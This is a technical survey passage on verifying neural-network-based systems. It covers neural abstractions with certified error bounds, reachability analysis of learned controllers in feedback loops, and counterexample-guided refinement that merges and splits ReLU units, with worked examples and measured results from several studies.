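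Edwards compared ReLU networks with affine pieces on a regular mesh. For a jet engine model with two variables, the mesh's error bound is 1.33 with 8 pieces, 0.33 with 32, and 0.083 with 128. Halving the width of the pieces cuts the bound to a quarter, as the h² rule predicts. The networks, which learn where to put the borders between pieces, averaged a bound of 0.11 with 9 pieces. For a steam governor with three variables, the mesh needed 192 pieces for a bound of 0.89, and networks with 27 pieces on average reached 0.27.

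The comparison somewhat favors the networks, because the mesh's bound comes from a general formula and its true error may be smaller. The mesh is also more dependable. Adding pieces always improves it, whereas half of the training attempts with the smallest network on a third system failed to meet even the initial target of 0.5.

### The 2023 measurements

The main experiments of Edwards and colleagues cover six systems. Five have points of infinite slope: a water tank with one variable, two systems called Non-Lipschitz 1 and Non-Lipschitz 2 with two variables each, and larger water tanks with four and six variables. The sixth is a neural ODE, a differential equation whose right-hand side is a trained neural network.

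For each system and shape, the team started four attempts in parallel from different random seeds, kept the first to succeed, and computed a flowpipe for one second of simulated time. They repeated this ten times, with a limit of 500 seconds for the flowpipe and 1,800 seconds overall. On the six-variable tank they tried only the affine shape. In total, three flowpipe computations failed and four experiments ran past the overall limit. The averages below exclude these. Times are in seconds, and the error bound is the sum of each variable's bound.

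| System | Shape | Error bound | Modes | Learning | Certification | Flowpipe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Water tank (1 variable) | constant | 0.22 | 5.3 | 7.20 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| | affine | 0.09 | 7.0 | 70.18 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| | sigmoid | 0.07 | 1 | 13.90 | 0.01 | 4.40 |
| Non-Lipschitz 2 (2 variables) | constant | 1.97 | 73.4 | 13.75 | 1.86 | 15.97 |
| | affine | 0.12 | 23.8 | 54.20 | 23.03 | 4.41 |
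| | sigmoid | 0.08 | 1 | 65.35 | 37.17 | 265.84 |
| Water tank (4 variables) | constant | 2.57 | 1.5 | 215.69 | 0.58 | 15.84 |
| | affine | 0.80 | 8.1 | 12.63 | 8.61 | 0.13 |
| | sigmoid | 0.35 | 1 | 46.00 | 57.09 | 29.91 |

On the one-variable tank, the flowpipe takes longer to compute as the abstraction becomes more precise. On the other two systems in the table, Non-Lipschitz 2 and the four-variable tank, the constant abstraction takes longer to analyse than the affine one, although it is the least precise. Even the fastest constant run was slower than the slowest affine run, at 8.51 seconds against 8.49 on Non-Lipschitz 2 and 0.20 against 0.17 on the four-variable tank. The constant abstraction also took longer than the affine one on the neural ODE. Of the five systems on which the team tried all three kinds of abstraction, the least precise one had the fastest flowpipe on only two.

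### Why the coarsest model was not always the cheapest

Edwards and colleagues attribute the slow flowpipe computation to the size of the error bound. A large disturbance spreads the reachable set quickly, so the set overlaps many modes at once, and the software has to follow the part in each mode and everything reachable from it. A separate test in the study supports this explanation, since flowpipe times fell with tighter bounds for individual regions, although the networks stayed the same.

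The number of modes does not fully explain how long flowpipes take to compute. On the four-variable tank, the constant abstractions had only one or two modes on average and the affine abstractions had eight, yet the flowpipes for the constant abstractions took about 120 times as long.

The constant abstractions in the study were also much worse than they needed to be. In Non-Lipschitz 2, one variable's rate of change ranges from −1 to 2 over the domain and the other's from 0 to 2. A model with one constant rate for each variable over the entire domain could have a summed error bound of 1.5 + 1 = 2.5. The trained networks, with 73 modes on average, reduced this only to 1.97. On the four-variable tank, a single well-chosen constant model would achieve 2.0, below the networks' average of 2.57.

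The loose bound is probably due to training. The slope of a step unit is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent does not work. Edwards and colleagues instead used particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate solutions move through the space of possible weights towards the best ones found so far. This method works less well as the number of weights grows. They also deliberately kept the training short, and they note that longer training might give better bounds. The result shows that a loose bound can cancel the advantage of a simple shape, but it does not show how well a carefully built constant abstraction would perform.

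The sigmoid abstractions were the most precise and used the smallest networks, but they were usually the slowest to analyse. On Non-Lipschitz 2, their error bound was two thirds of the affine bound, and their flowpipes took 60 times as long to compute. It is hard to tell how much of that factor comes from the shape, because each shape had its own analysis tool. PHAVer, SpaceEx and Flow* differ in age, algorithms and settings as well as in the models they accept. The networks also differed in size, from 10 sigmoid units to 24 step units on this system.

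The results for the larger water tanks also provide little evidence about systems with many interacting variables. In the four-variable tank, the only nonlinear term is one square root, and the other three rates are linear. A single affine formula for the whole domain, without a network, would have a bound of 0.125. All of the successful affine networks had a bound of 0.80, so that figure was presumably a target set in advance that was easy to certify.

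Edwards and colleagues timed flowpipes without checking them against any bad states. They considered any choice of bad states arbitrary, because the states an abstraction can exclude depend on its error bound. A flowpipe computed in a hundredth of a second may still be too wide to prove anything useful. Edwards and colleagues recommend constant abstractions for easy safety questions, where a wide flowpipe is enough, and affine or sigmoid abstractions for questions where the margin is small.

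### When an abstraction repays its construction

An engineer learns and certifies each abstraction once, but has to compute a new flowpipe for each new set of starting states. A new set of bad states adds almost no work, since the engineer only has to check whether it overlaps the flowpipe already computed.

Which shape of abstraction takes the least total time depends on how many sets of starting states need a flowpipe. On Non-Lipschitz 2, a constant abstraction takes about 16 seconds to build and another 16 for each flowpipe, while an affine one takes 77 seconds to build and about 4 for each flowpipe. If later flowpipes take as long as the first, the affine abstraction takes less total time for six or more sets of starting states. On the six-variable tank, the affine abstraction took 425 seconds on average to learn and certify, and its flowpipe took 0.26 seconds.

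The alternative is to analyse the reference model directly. Suppose building an abstraction takes C units of computation, each query on it takes a, and each query on the reference model takes b. The abstraction saves computation overall after C/(b − a) queries if a is less than b, and never does otherwise.

The 2023 study made this comparison for its neural ODE, a network with three hidden layers that the team had trained on data from a two-variable system. Flow* needed 205 seconds to compute the flowpipe directly. Using an abstraction took at most 138 seconds, including learning and certification, even with the slow sigmoid shape. The affine shape averaged 18 seconds, of which the flowpipe took 0.04, so it saved time even for a single query. However, it added a summed error bound of 0.20 that direct analysis would not.

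Flow* can also trade precision for speed by using lower-order polynomials, but the study did not test how much faster this could make it. The study left out GoTube and NNV, which specialise in neural ODEs but cannot handle the disturbance in an abstraction. The comparison therefore shows only that abstraction helped one general-purpose tool on one model.

Edwards's thesis adds six complete safety checks with chosen bad states, all using affine abstractions. Every check through an abstraction proved safety. The last column below is calculated from the formula, and times are in seconds.

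| System | Direct analysis with Flow* | Learning and certification | Check on the abstraction | Abstraction repays its cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jet engine | 1.3 | 213 | 1.8 | never |
| Steam governor | 62 | 219 | 0.5 | on the fourth query |
| Exponential | failed after 1,034 | 305 | 3.3 | on the first query |
| Water tank | not possible | 48 | 0.05 | on the first query |
| Non-Lipschitz 1 | not possible | 13.5 | 5.5 | on the first query |
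| Non-Lipschitz 2 | not possible | 46 | 5.1 | on the first query |

Abstracting the jet engine wastes time, because Flow* can already analyze the original equations easily. Abstraction is most useful where direct analysis fails. On the Exponential system, whose equations nest one function inside another, the error in Flow* grew out of control before the time horizon. On the last three systems, Flow* could not start because of the infinite slopes.

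Certification took between 80% and 90% of the total time on the first three systems, so a faster certifier would lower the break-even point. Another version of the paper by Mathiesen and colleagues gives much shorter times for their box method than the version described in the previous section, such as 0.18 seconds instead of 12.59 for the steam governor's 12-unit network. It also includes a seven-variable spacecraft model, which the box method certified in 94.51 seconds and dReal could not certify within an hour. If certification inside the training loop became that fast, the steam governor's abstraction would take little more than its 42 seconds of learning to produce and would make up for that time on the first query, but the jet engine's abstraction would still never do so.

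### Later comparisons

More recent work has compared reachability tools on shared problems, mostly systems that contain neural networks. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) tested its tool, OvertPoly, against OVERTVerify and CORA. On one small benchmark, all three finished in under two seconds. CORA was the fastest, but its reachable set was about 35 times as large as the one from OVERTVerify, the most precise of the three. CORA was still precise enough to prove the property on an adaptive cruise control problem. Both it and OvertPoly did so in under 15 seconds, more than nine times as fast as OVERTVerify.

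On two harder benchmarks, CORA's sets were too loose to prove the property. One was TORA, a model of an oscillating cart with a rotating actuator, where the property depends on every state variable. OvertPoly also ran about 1.8 times as fast as CORA there. As in the 2023 study, the looser analysis was faster on easy problems and could be slower on harder ones.

*Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) compares tools on a smaller task, bounding the outputs of a single network with smooth activations. CORA was again the fastest, taking at most 0.13 seconds per network. Another tool, NNV, produced output intervals 35.5% to 103.8% wider than those from the paper's own method, which solves an optimisation problem that takes more computation. The gap generally grew with the width of the network's layers.

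All of these comparisons change several things at once, as the 2023 study did. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems*, compared two versions of their software that differ only in the choice of polynomial. The software advances a set step by step and replaces each nonlinear function with a polynomial plus a certified error. A Taylor polynomial is most accurate at the centre of an interval and gets worse towards the ends, while a Chebyshev polynomial spreads its error over the whole interval. For the same interval and degree N, one standard error bound is 2ᴺ times smaller for the Chebyshev version, or 16 times smaller at degree 4, which they used for the safety checks.

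The task was to prove that each of two systems stays within fixed limits for 100 steps and ends close to its resting point. The first system was an oscillator whose damping weakens as the oscillator moves away from the centre. In the second, a sigmoid switches the damping smoothly between two levels. The Taylor and Chebyshev versions both proved the property on both systems for a small set of starting states, but only the Chebyshev version did so for a larger set. Simulations of 50,000 runs for each case found no violation, so the Taylor version's failures were almost certainly false alarms.

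On the second system, the Taylor version's set was 2.7 times as large as the Chebyshev version's after 17 steps, 7.8 times after 20 and 30 times after 21, and then the computation broke down. This growth is faster than the exponential growth in the formula for a fixed ε because the error here grows with the set. As the set widens, the polynomial has to cover a wider interval, where it is less accurate, and the extra error widens the set again.

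The bound was 16 times tighter, but the largest set of starting states that the software could handle grew by only 9% to 22% on these two kinds of system. The extra precision changed the verdict only for starting sets in the narrow range between the two versions' limits, because both versions succeeded on smaller sets and failed on larger ones. Xie and Alanwar attribute the remaining limit to the way both versions store sets, which loses precision however good the polynomials are. The two versions gave identical results on systems whose equations are already polynomials.

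## Learned controllers inside a feedback loop

The systems in the 2023 study had no separate controller. When a neural network chooses the actions, the software has to bound both those actions and the machine's response to them. A loose bound on the actions widens the set of possible states, which gives the network a wider range of inputs and loosens the bound on its next actions.

### One control cycle

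The analysis repeats the same cycle for each reading of the state, with the action held constant until the next reading:

1. Enclose all the states the machine can be in when the controller takes its reading.
2. Bound the actions that the network can choose from those states.
3. Compute every state the machine can pass through before the next reading, and check these states against the bad ones.
4. Start the next cycle from the states that are possible at the end of the interval.

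Step 3 has to cover the time between readings because a car can hit something in that time. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) covers this time by adding the action to the state variables, with a rate of change of zero. The network sets this variable at each reading, and ordinary flowpipe software can then advance the enlarged state in small time steps.

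In discrete time, one function can describe a full cycle of the feedback loop. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, write the next state as g(x) = f(x, π(x)), where x is the current state, π is the controller and f is the physics. Their software bounds g over a box of states, uses those bounds as the next box, and repeats.

### Losing the link between state and action

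In one example, a machine's state x follows the rule next x = x + u, where u is the action. The controller's output u always lies within 0.05 of −0.5x, which pushes the state back towards zero. The starting states run from −1 to 1.

Suppose the software stores a range for the state and a separate range for the action. From the starting states, the action can be anywhere from −0.55 to 0.55. Adding the two ranges puts the next state between −1.55 and 1.55. From there the action can be anywhere from −0.825 to 0.825, so the state after two steps lies between −2.375 and 2.375.

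Now suppose the software stores the action as a formula, u = −0.5x + e, with e between −0.05 and 0.05. Substituting this into the rule gives next x = 0.5x + e, so the state lies between −0.55 and 0.55 after one step and between −0.325 and 0.325 after two.

| What the software stores about the action | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a range | ±1 | ±1.55 | ±2.375 |
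| a linear function of the state, plus an error | ±1 | ±0.55 | ±0.325 |

Both calculations are sound, but the first includes state-action pairs that never occur. It pairs the state 1 with the action 0.55, although the controller's output at that state is between −0.55 and −0.45, so in effect it also covers a controller that pushes the state away from zero. If states of 1.5 and above are bad, the first calculation cannot rule out a bad state after one step, while the second proves safety for any horizon.

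Cutting the starting states into smaller pieces restores some of the link between state and action. With four pieces, each 0.5 wide, the top piece runs from 0.5 to 1 and its actions range from −0.55 to −0.2, so its next states reach at most 0.8. With twenty pieces, the maximum falls to 0.6, close to the 0.55 that the formula gives. But in a system with six variables, twenty pieces per variable would mean 64 million pieces.

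The same thing happens whenever a quantity appears more than once in a calculation and the software treats each appearance as a separate variable. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov, 2026) calls this the dependency problem. The paper aims to prove that neighbouring runs of a system converge, which requires a certain quantity never to be positive. In its one-variable illustration, that quantity is 2a(b + a(c + 0.5)), with a between 0.5 and 1, b between −2 and −1.5, and c between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic on this formula gives a range from −5 to 0, which is enough for the proof. Multiplying out the brackets first gives an equal formula for all values of a, b and c, but interval arithmetic then gives −5.75 to 1.5, which includes positive values and so is not enough.

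### Output intervals

The coarsest abstraction of a controller keeps only the smallest and largest value of each action and discards information about which states lead to which actions. It requires very little computation. *Interval reachability of nonlinear dynamical systems with neural network controllers* describes a method that embeds the closed loop in a larger system and runs that system once to compute boxes containing all the reachable states. When the boxes are too wide, the method partitions the states, and its parameters control how much time this takes.

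How much precision an interval loses depends on how many states it has to cover. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) compares two ways of analysing a small rover that drives at 1 metre per second towards an obstacle. A network with two hidden layers of 128 units steers the rover, using position estimates that can be off by half a metre along each axis and a heading estimate that can be off by 0.1 radians. Both analyses look for the starting states from which the rover might crash.

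Lin and colleagues compared their method with NNV, an established tool that bounds the network's output for a whole set of states, moves the set through the physics, and encloses the result in a box at every step. Their method also uses intervals for the controller's output, but it computes a separate interval at each of a million grid points, which preserves most of the link between state and action. NNV's set of possibly unsafe starting states was 1.9 times as large as theirs for a horizon of half a second, and 3.2 times as large for two and a half seconds. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, and the grid method took about 27 seconds on a graphics processor.

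Coarse intervals explain only part of the factor of 3.2, because the two tools also treat the physics differently. The grid method solves a differential equation numerically at the grid points, so its guarantee assumes the numerical error there is negligible. It also needs a hundred points along every axis. In another test, the perception error grew with time, which added time as a fourth axis and brought the grid to 100 million points. Bounding the network's output then took about 30 minutes.

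### A fixed action for each cell

Another way to preserve the link is to divide the possible inputs into cells and assign one action to each. An ordinary network's output varies within a cell, so this is an approximation, and a sound abstraction would have to add an error bound. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) avoid the error by using a controller that is already constant on each cell. Their Differentiable Weightless Controllers round each sensor value to one of a limited number of levels and pass the result through a circuit of lookup tables, which gradient descent can still train.

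With such a controller, the software can determine the exact action for any box that lies within one cell. However, it has to track more boxes, because the set of next states may overlap several cells after each step and must then be cut along their borders. Merging boxes that fall in the same cell saves time, but the merged box also includes the gaps between them.

Kresse and colleagues use this structure in ReachECO, a procedure that repairs a controller when a safety check fails. The obvious repair, forbidding the last action before the violation, often comes too late. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If it is 20 metres from an obstacle, every available action ends in a collision, so the repair has to change what the car does earlier.

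ReachECO computes the reachable boxes forward until one of them leads to a bad state. It then tries other actions for that box. If none works, it goes back to the previous box and looks for a safe continuation that is one step longer. Because an action can lead to several boxes, the search has to find a safe action for each of them. It keeps going back until it finds a safe continuation or reaches the starting states.

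Repairs for different failures can require different actions in the same cell, so a constraint solver looks for a single assignment of actions that satisfies them all and stays close to the original controller. If the conflict can't be resolved, ReachECO searches further back. Once it has a consistent repair, it resumes the forward computation from the earliest step that the changes affect. The repair is a small circuit that adds a correction in the chosen cells and leaves the controller unchanged elsewhere.

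Kresse and colleagues prove that any controller the procedure returns as certified is safe for the stated horizon, provided the enclosures of the physics are sound. They also prove that the procedure always stops, though it may return "unknown". It is guaranteed to find a repair only if one exists among the actions it searches and the enclosures are tight enough to prove that the repair is safe.

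The main test of ReachECO is adaptive cruise control, in which a car follows another that moves at constant speed. ReachECO repaired all five trained controllers and certified them for an unlimited horizon, which is possible because the computation reaches a point where no new states appear. The repairs also raised the controllers' average reward from 2,434 to 3,861.

The procedure's running time depended heavily on what information it had about the "losing" states, from which a collision is unavoidable. The table gives averages and standard deviations over the five controllers for the smaller of two sets of starting states.

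| Knowledge of the losing states | Verification and repair (seconds) |
| --- | --- |
| none beyond the bad states themselves | 163 ± 103 |
| learned during the search | 29 ± 20 |
| part of the set, computed beforehand | 11 ± 5 |
| the exact set | 3 ± 1 |

Knowing the losing states saves time because the search can reject an action as soon as it leads into one, without following the car to the crash. Limiting the search to one alternative action, full braking, cut the time from 29 seconds to 5 when losing states were learned during the search. On the larger set of starting states, ReachECO with full braking took 19 seconds and changed 12.6% of the controller's actions. With the exact losing set and a wider choice of actions, it took 2 seconds and changed 8.2%. Alternating verification with retraining on the same type of controller took 25 seconds and changed 96.9%.

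A very fine partition can still be practical because the software only has to handle the cells that the reachable boxes enter. On a docking task, ReachECO certified all three controllers until they docked. It changed 3,309 cells in the controller that had been unsafe most often. That is less than 0.001% of the controller's cells, which implies a total of more than 330 million.

For a simulated car, 1,000 random runs of the original controller showed no unsafe behaviour, but the reachability check found a possible violation after three steps. ReachECO ran for 42 seconds and changed 39 cells, after which the check passed. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the possible violation was rare but real or an artefact of loose enclosures. Changing the controller, unlike refining the abstraction, works for both real and false alarms, but it alters behaviour that may have been harmless.

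All three tasks have few state variables, and the enclosures of the physics are fairly coarse and specific to each task. Kresse and colleagues name higher-dimensional systems as the main remaining challenge, because both verification and the search for repairs have to scale.

### Linear models with bounded noise

A linear model keeps the main trend of the controller's response within a region and treats the rest as error. In the two-step example, the linear model was u = −0.5x + e, where e is the error. For a real network, a method such as CROWN has to find the formula and prove a bound on the error.

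A very small network shows how. Let

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x),

which is just −0.5x written with two ReLU units, and let x again run from −1 to 1. With intervals, each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so u is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the next state x + u is between −1.5 and 1.5. CROWN uses two lines for each unit instead: over this range, ReLU(x) lies below 0.5x + 0.5 and above αx, for any slope α from 0 to 1. With α = 0.5 for both units, u is within 0.25 of −0.5x, and the next state is between −0.75 and 0.75.

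The choice of α can tighten the result further. With α = 1, u is within 0.25 of −0.75x. This approximates the controller no more closely than before, but the next state is now within 0.25 of 0.25x, so it lies between −0.5 and 0.5, which is the exact range. The verifier α,β-CROWN tunes such slopes automatically. Li and colleagues give it the controller and the physics as one function, so it can choose the slopes that best bound the next state, even when other slopes would approximate the action equally well.

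If the bounds are still too loose, the program splits the box of states and bounds each part, handling tens of thousands of parts at once on a graphics processor. A common rule is to split the variable with the largest product of bound slope and box width. By default, the program refines its bounds for up to 360 seconds, but the user can change this limit. The tutorial's example of bounding one step limits refinement to 30 seconds and 100 rounds of splitting. With a limit of one round, the program returns the first bound without refining it. Stopping early leaves the bounds looser but still valid.

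The step-by-step method in the tutorial still loses information between steps because it stores the next states as a box. A box has a range for position and a range for speed, but doesn't show that the faster cars are further along the road. Bounding several steps together can keep this information. Shen and Chou tested both approaches over ten steps on a network that predicts a system's next state and has three hidden layers of 96 units. Applying CROWN jointly across the steps gave slightly tighter sets, but their own program, which works through the steps one at a time, was about 100 times as fast.

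A looser bounding method that splits the set of starting states can sometimes give better results than a tighter method that doesn't. An earlier method solved a semidefinite program, a type of optimisation problem which is fairly slow to solve. *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (2021) replaced this with a linear program, which is faster but less precise, and used some of the time saved to split the starting states. The resulting bounds were ten times as tight as the earlier method's and took half as long to compute.

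### A linear model of a controller that sees

Splitting the inputs is infeasible for a controller that reads camera images. The LinearizeNN benchmark avoids this problem by replacing the camera. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the benchmark as one of the competition's regular tasks. Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University proposed the benchmark, which is based on their earlier work on approximating controllers with linear models.

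The controller steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. The benchmark replaces the camera with a generator, a network trained to produce realistic images. The generator's four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two latent variables between −0.8 and 0.8 that represent changes in the surroundings. The generator's image goes directly into the controller, so the two form a single network with about 203,000 parameters and only those four inputs.

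The benchmark divides the inputs into regions and gives each a linear model of the controller. The verifier has to decide whether

Ax + b + L ≤ N(x) ≤ Ax + b + U

for every input x in the region, where N is the combined network, Ax + b the linear model, and L and U the margins for error. This is the neural abstraction inequality from earlier with the roles changed, since here the network is the reference model and a simple formula stands for it. If the inequality holds in regions that cover all the relevant states, an engineer can compute reachable sets with the linear models and the results will also hold for the network.

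The input x appears on both sides of the comparison, which the competition's original file format could not express. The proposers therefore added a connection that copies the inputs to the network's output, followed by a layer that computes the linear expression. The 2026 edition has 10 networks and 60 such questions, with a total time limit of 15 hours, or 15 minutes per question on average.

A proof of this kind covers only the images that the generator can produce. If glare or a parked vehicle creates an image outside that set, the linear model may not include the controller's response. The margin accounts for the error between the linear model and the network, but not for the difference between the generator and a camera.

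Lin and colleagues studied a similar taxiing problem without modelling images. They measured the errors in a vision network's estimates of position and heading on simulated runway images, then allowed any error up to a fixed bound. The aircraft moved at 5 metres per second and had to stay within 10 metres of the centre line for 20 seconds. They proved this for a bound that covered 99.68% of the errors in the test data. With a bound that covered 99.7%, the original controller failed the check, but one with different steering gains passed.

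The approach doesn't depend on how realistic a generator is, but it ignores any relation between the aircraft's position and the error in its estimate. It also excludes the largest observed errors. Since an aircraft processes many images in 20 seconds, the share of runs with at least one error beyond the bound may be well above 0.32%.

### Smaller networks with a certified difference

A linear model may need many regions to follow a strongly curved controller. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems*, Xiang and Shao (2023) keep the controller's nonlinear shape by replacing the network with a smaller one. They define the reduction precision ρ as the largest distance between the two networks' outputs when both receive the same input from a given set.

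To compute ρ, Xiang and Shao build a combined network that runs the original and small networks side by side. If the small network has fewer layers, extra layers pass its values along unchanged. A final layer subtracts one output from the other, so any tool that bounds a network's output can bound the difference. Bounding it takes a lot of computation because the combined network is larger than the original, but this is done only once, and the reachability analysis afterwards uses the small network at every control step. Xiang and Shao report that the method considerably shortened verification on an adaptive cruise control problem.

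The formula for transferring the result back to the original network contains an error that would break inclusion. It enlarges the small network's output set by ρ/2 in every direction, but the definition of ρ requires the full ρ. For example, if the original network always outputs 1 and the small one always outputs 0, then ρ is 1. Enlarging the small network's output by 0.5 gives the range from −0.5 to 0.5, which doesn't contain 1. Using the printed formula could therefore lead to an unsafe controller being certified as safe.

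*Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems with Tunable Accuracy and Efficiency* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) combines network reduction with hybrid zonotopes, a more exact way of storing sets. A hybrid zonotope uses binary variables to represent a finite, possibly disconnected union of flat-sided shapes. According to *Hybrid Zonotope Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (2024), it can represent a ReLU network exactly. The number of pieces can grow quickly with the number of units, so a smaller network makes the exact representation more practical. The user can choose how much accuracy to give up in the reduction.

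### Taylor models

Taylor models, the polynomials with error intervals that Flow* uses, can represent how the action depends on the state, even when that dependence is nonlinear. *ReachNN* (2019) applied this idea to controllers by replacing the network with a polynomial of a chosen degree and bounding the difference. Flow* then computed the flowpipes. The drawback is that the number of terms in a polynomial grows rapidly with its degree and the number of variables.

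Shen and Chou's program, DiffReach, uses restricted Taylor models that suit a graphics processor. These models keep all the linear terms but only a few of the quadratic ones, so storage grows with the square of the number of state variables instead of the cube. At each control reading, CROWN encloses the network between two lines with the same slope. Together these lines amount to a linear function plus an interval, which is a Taylor model of degree one, so the program can pass the result directly to the physics calculation.

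According to Shen and Chou, earlier tools that combined Taylor models with CROWN typically converted the state set to intervals before each call to the network. This discards the relations among the state variables that the Taylor model had captured, and the loss accumulates over long horizons. On a quadrotor's equations, they compared DiffReach with immrax, which uses intervals throughout. immrax was slightly faster, but its sets were much larger, and in up to 95% of cases they grew until the numbers overflowed. Dividing the starting states into 64 parts did not remove most of the excess size.

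Splitting was more useful with Taylor models. In one test, dividing the starting set into eight parts cut the volume of the computed set from 91.94 to 27.56, while the running time rose from 2.1 to 4.8 milliseconds. The program can also compute how its result changes with the settings of the bounds. Twenty rounds of gradient-based adjustment to these settings reduced the volume to 18.18 but took 108 milliseconds, over twenty times as long as splitting.

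The program also handles more variables than the methods described so far. For six coupled quadrotors with 72 state variables, it computed enclosing sets for 100 time steps in 0.20 seconds, compared with 0.14 seconds for a single quadrotor with 12. The sets were on average 1.37 times as wide in the position variables as those found by simulating 100,000 random starting points. Simulation misses some reachable states, so the true average ratio is at most 1.37. The results were looser for a robot arm with ten joints. The computed range of its hand was 1.75 times the simulated width in one direction and 1.96 times in the other, and 512 splits reduced these ratios to 1.53 and 1.44.

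With a neural controller in the loop, the excess volume grows with the horizon. For a quadrotor with a learned controller, the median volume of DiffReach's sets was 1.9 times the simulated volume over the basic horizon and 18.6 times over a horizon five times as long. These medians exclude cases in which the set became infinite, which made up 42% of cases without splitting. Eight splits along the quadrotor's orientation angles lowered the median ratio for the longer horizon to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

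DiffReach can also be used during training to produce controllers that are easier to enclose. Shen and Chou add a penalty for large reachable sets to the usual training objective, starting with short horizons and gradually extending them. In their tests on quadrotors and on pushing a T-shaped object, the resulting networks performed almost as well as ordinary ones and had much smaller reachable sets. On a real robot arm, a planner that used these sets updated its plan about ten times a second. The guarantee in that test applied to a learned model of the object's motion. Shen and Chou suggest bounding the model's error separately, for example with conformal prediction.

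## Refining an abstraction only where the proof fails

The methods described so far fix an abstraction's precision before anyone knows how much the proof needs. Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, or CEGAR, starts with a very coarse abstraction and adds detail only after a proof attempt fails. The traffic light with merged green and yellow states was a small example. The procedure has four steps:

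1. Build a coarse abstraction that includes every behaviour of the reference model.
2. Try to prove the safety property on the abstraction. If this works, the reference model is safe too, and the procedure stops.
3. If the attempt produces a counterexample, run the reference model on it. If the reference model also violates the property, the violation is real, and the procedure stops.
4. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious. Add detail to the part of the abstraction that produced it and return to step 2.

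The training loop for neural abstractions also uses counterexamples, but these are states that violate the error bound, so the abstraction is not valid until the loop ends. In CEGAR, inclusion holds from the start and refinement changes only the precision.

### Merging neurons

*An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) applies CEGAR to ReLU networks with a single output. The property to prove is that the output never exceeds some limit. Many other properties can be put in this form by adding a few units to the end of the network. The abstraction is a smaller network whose output is at least as large as the original's for every input, so if the smaller network stays within the limit, the original does too.

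The method shrinks the network by merging units in the same layer. Take a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and three hidden units:

A = ReLU(x), B = ReLU(2x), C = ReLU(10x), output = A + B + C.

The output is 13x, so its maximum is 13. Suppose the limit is 25. The method can replace A, B and C with one unit whose incoming weight is the largest of theirs, 10, and whose outgoing weight is the sum of theirs, 3. The abstract network is then 3 ReLU(10x). The merged unit's value is at least as large as that of each unit it replaces, and the output includes it three times, so the output cannot be smaller than before.

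This works only if all the merged units push the output in the same direction. If a larger value of a unit lowers the output, the method must use the smallest incoming weight instead of the largest. In a deeper network, one unit can raise the output along one path and lower it along another. Before merging, the method replaces such a unit with copies that each only raise or only lower the output. The copying leaves the network's output unchanged but makes the hidden layers up to four times as large. Merging as far as possible then leaves at most four units in each hidden layer.

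Inputs to the merged units must also be nonnegative. Outputs from earlier ReLU units always are, but a network's raw inputs can be negative. At x = −1, for example, units with incoming weights −2 and 1 output 2 and 0, while a merged unit with weight 1 outputs 0, which is too small, so inclusion would fail. Shifting the input range to start at zero and adjusting the units' biases to match avoids the problem.

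### Splitting them again

At x = 1 the merged network outputs 30, above the limit of 25. The original outputs 13 there, so the counterexample is spurious and the method has to split off one of the units. For each original unit, it multiplies the difference in incoming weight from the merged unit by the difference in value at the counterexample, then splits off the unit with the largest product. For A, both the weight and the value went from 1 to 10, so the product is 9 × 9 = 81. For B it is 64 and for C it is 0. Splitting off A gives ReLU(x) + 2 ReLU(10x), which never exceeds 21, so the proof succeeds with two hidden units instead of three.

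The rule does not always make the best choice, as a limit of 20 shows:

| Network | Hidden units | Largest output | Limit of 25 | Limit of 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| all three merged | 1 | 30 | spurious counterexample | spurious counterexample |
| A split off | 2 | 21 | proved | spurious counterexample |
| C split off | 2 | 14 | proved | proved |
| original | 3 | 13 | proved | proved |

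With the lower limit, the method would split off A, fail, and restore the original network at the next split, although splitting off C would have been enough. Choosing a bad split wastes time but cannot produce a false proof, because every network in the table outputs at least as much as the original.

### The first measurements

Elboher and colleagues tested the method on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Each network has 5 inputs, 300 hidden units and 5 outputs. They compared Marabou, the solver described earlier, with and without abstraction, and allowed 20 hours per query.

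On 90 queries about the advice itself, Marabou solved 58 with abstraction and 35 without. On the queries that both versions solved, the median time was 17 minutes with abstraction and almost 18 hours without. Another 900 queries checked robustness, which means that a small change to the input does not change the advice. Abstraction reduced the number of these solved from 893 to 805, although the median time on the queries that both versions solved fell from 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds.

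The final abstract networks for the solved robustness queries averaged 104 units, a third of the original 310. For the other 90 queries they averaged 385, more than the original, because the copying step had enlarged the networks before any merging. Elboher and colleagues suggest that these networks were still easier to verify because many of their units remained merged.

### Better merges and reused work

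These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) reduced the growth caused by copying to a factor of two and added a second way to remove units, called freezing, which replaces a unit with a constant that the unit can never exceed. In the example, A never exceeds 1 and B never exceeds 2, so freezing both gives 3 + ReLU(10x). This network has one hidden unit and a maximum of 13, which is enough to prove either limit without refinement.

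They also found that the order of merging units in two neighbouring layers can change the resulting network, so undoing the steps in an arbitrary order could break inclusion. Their program records which steps depend on which, and undoes a step only when no remaining step depends on it.

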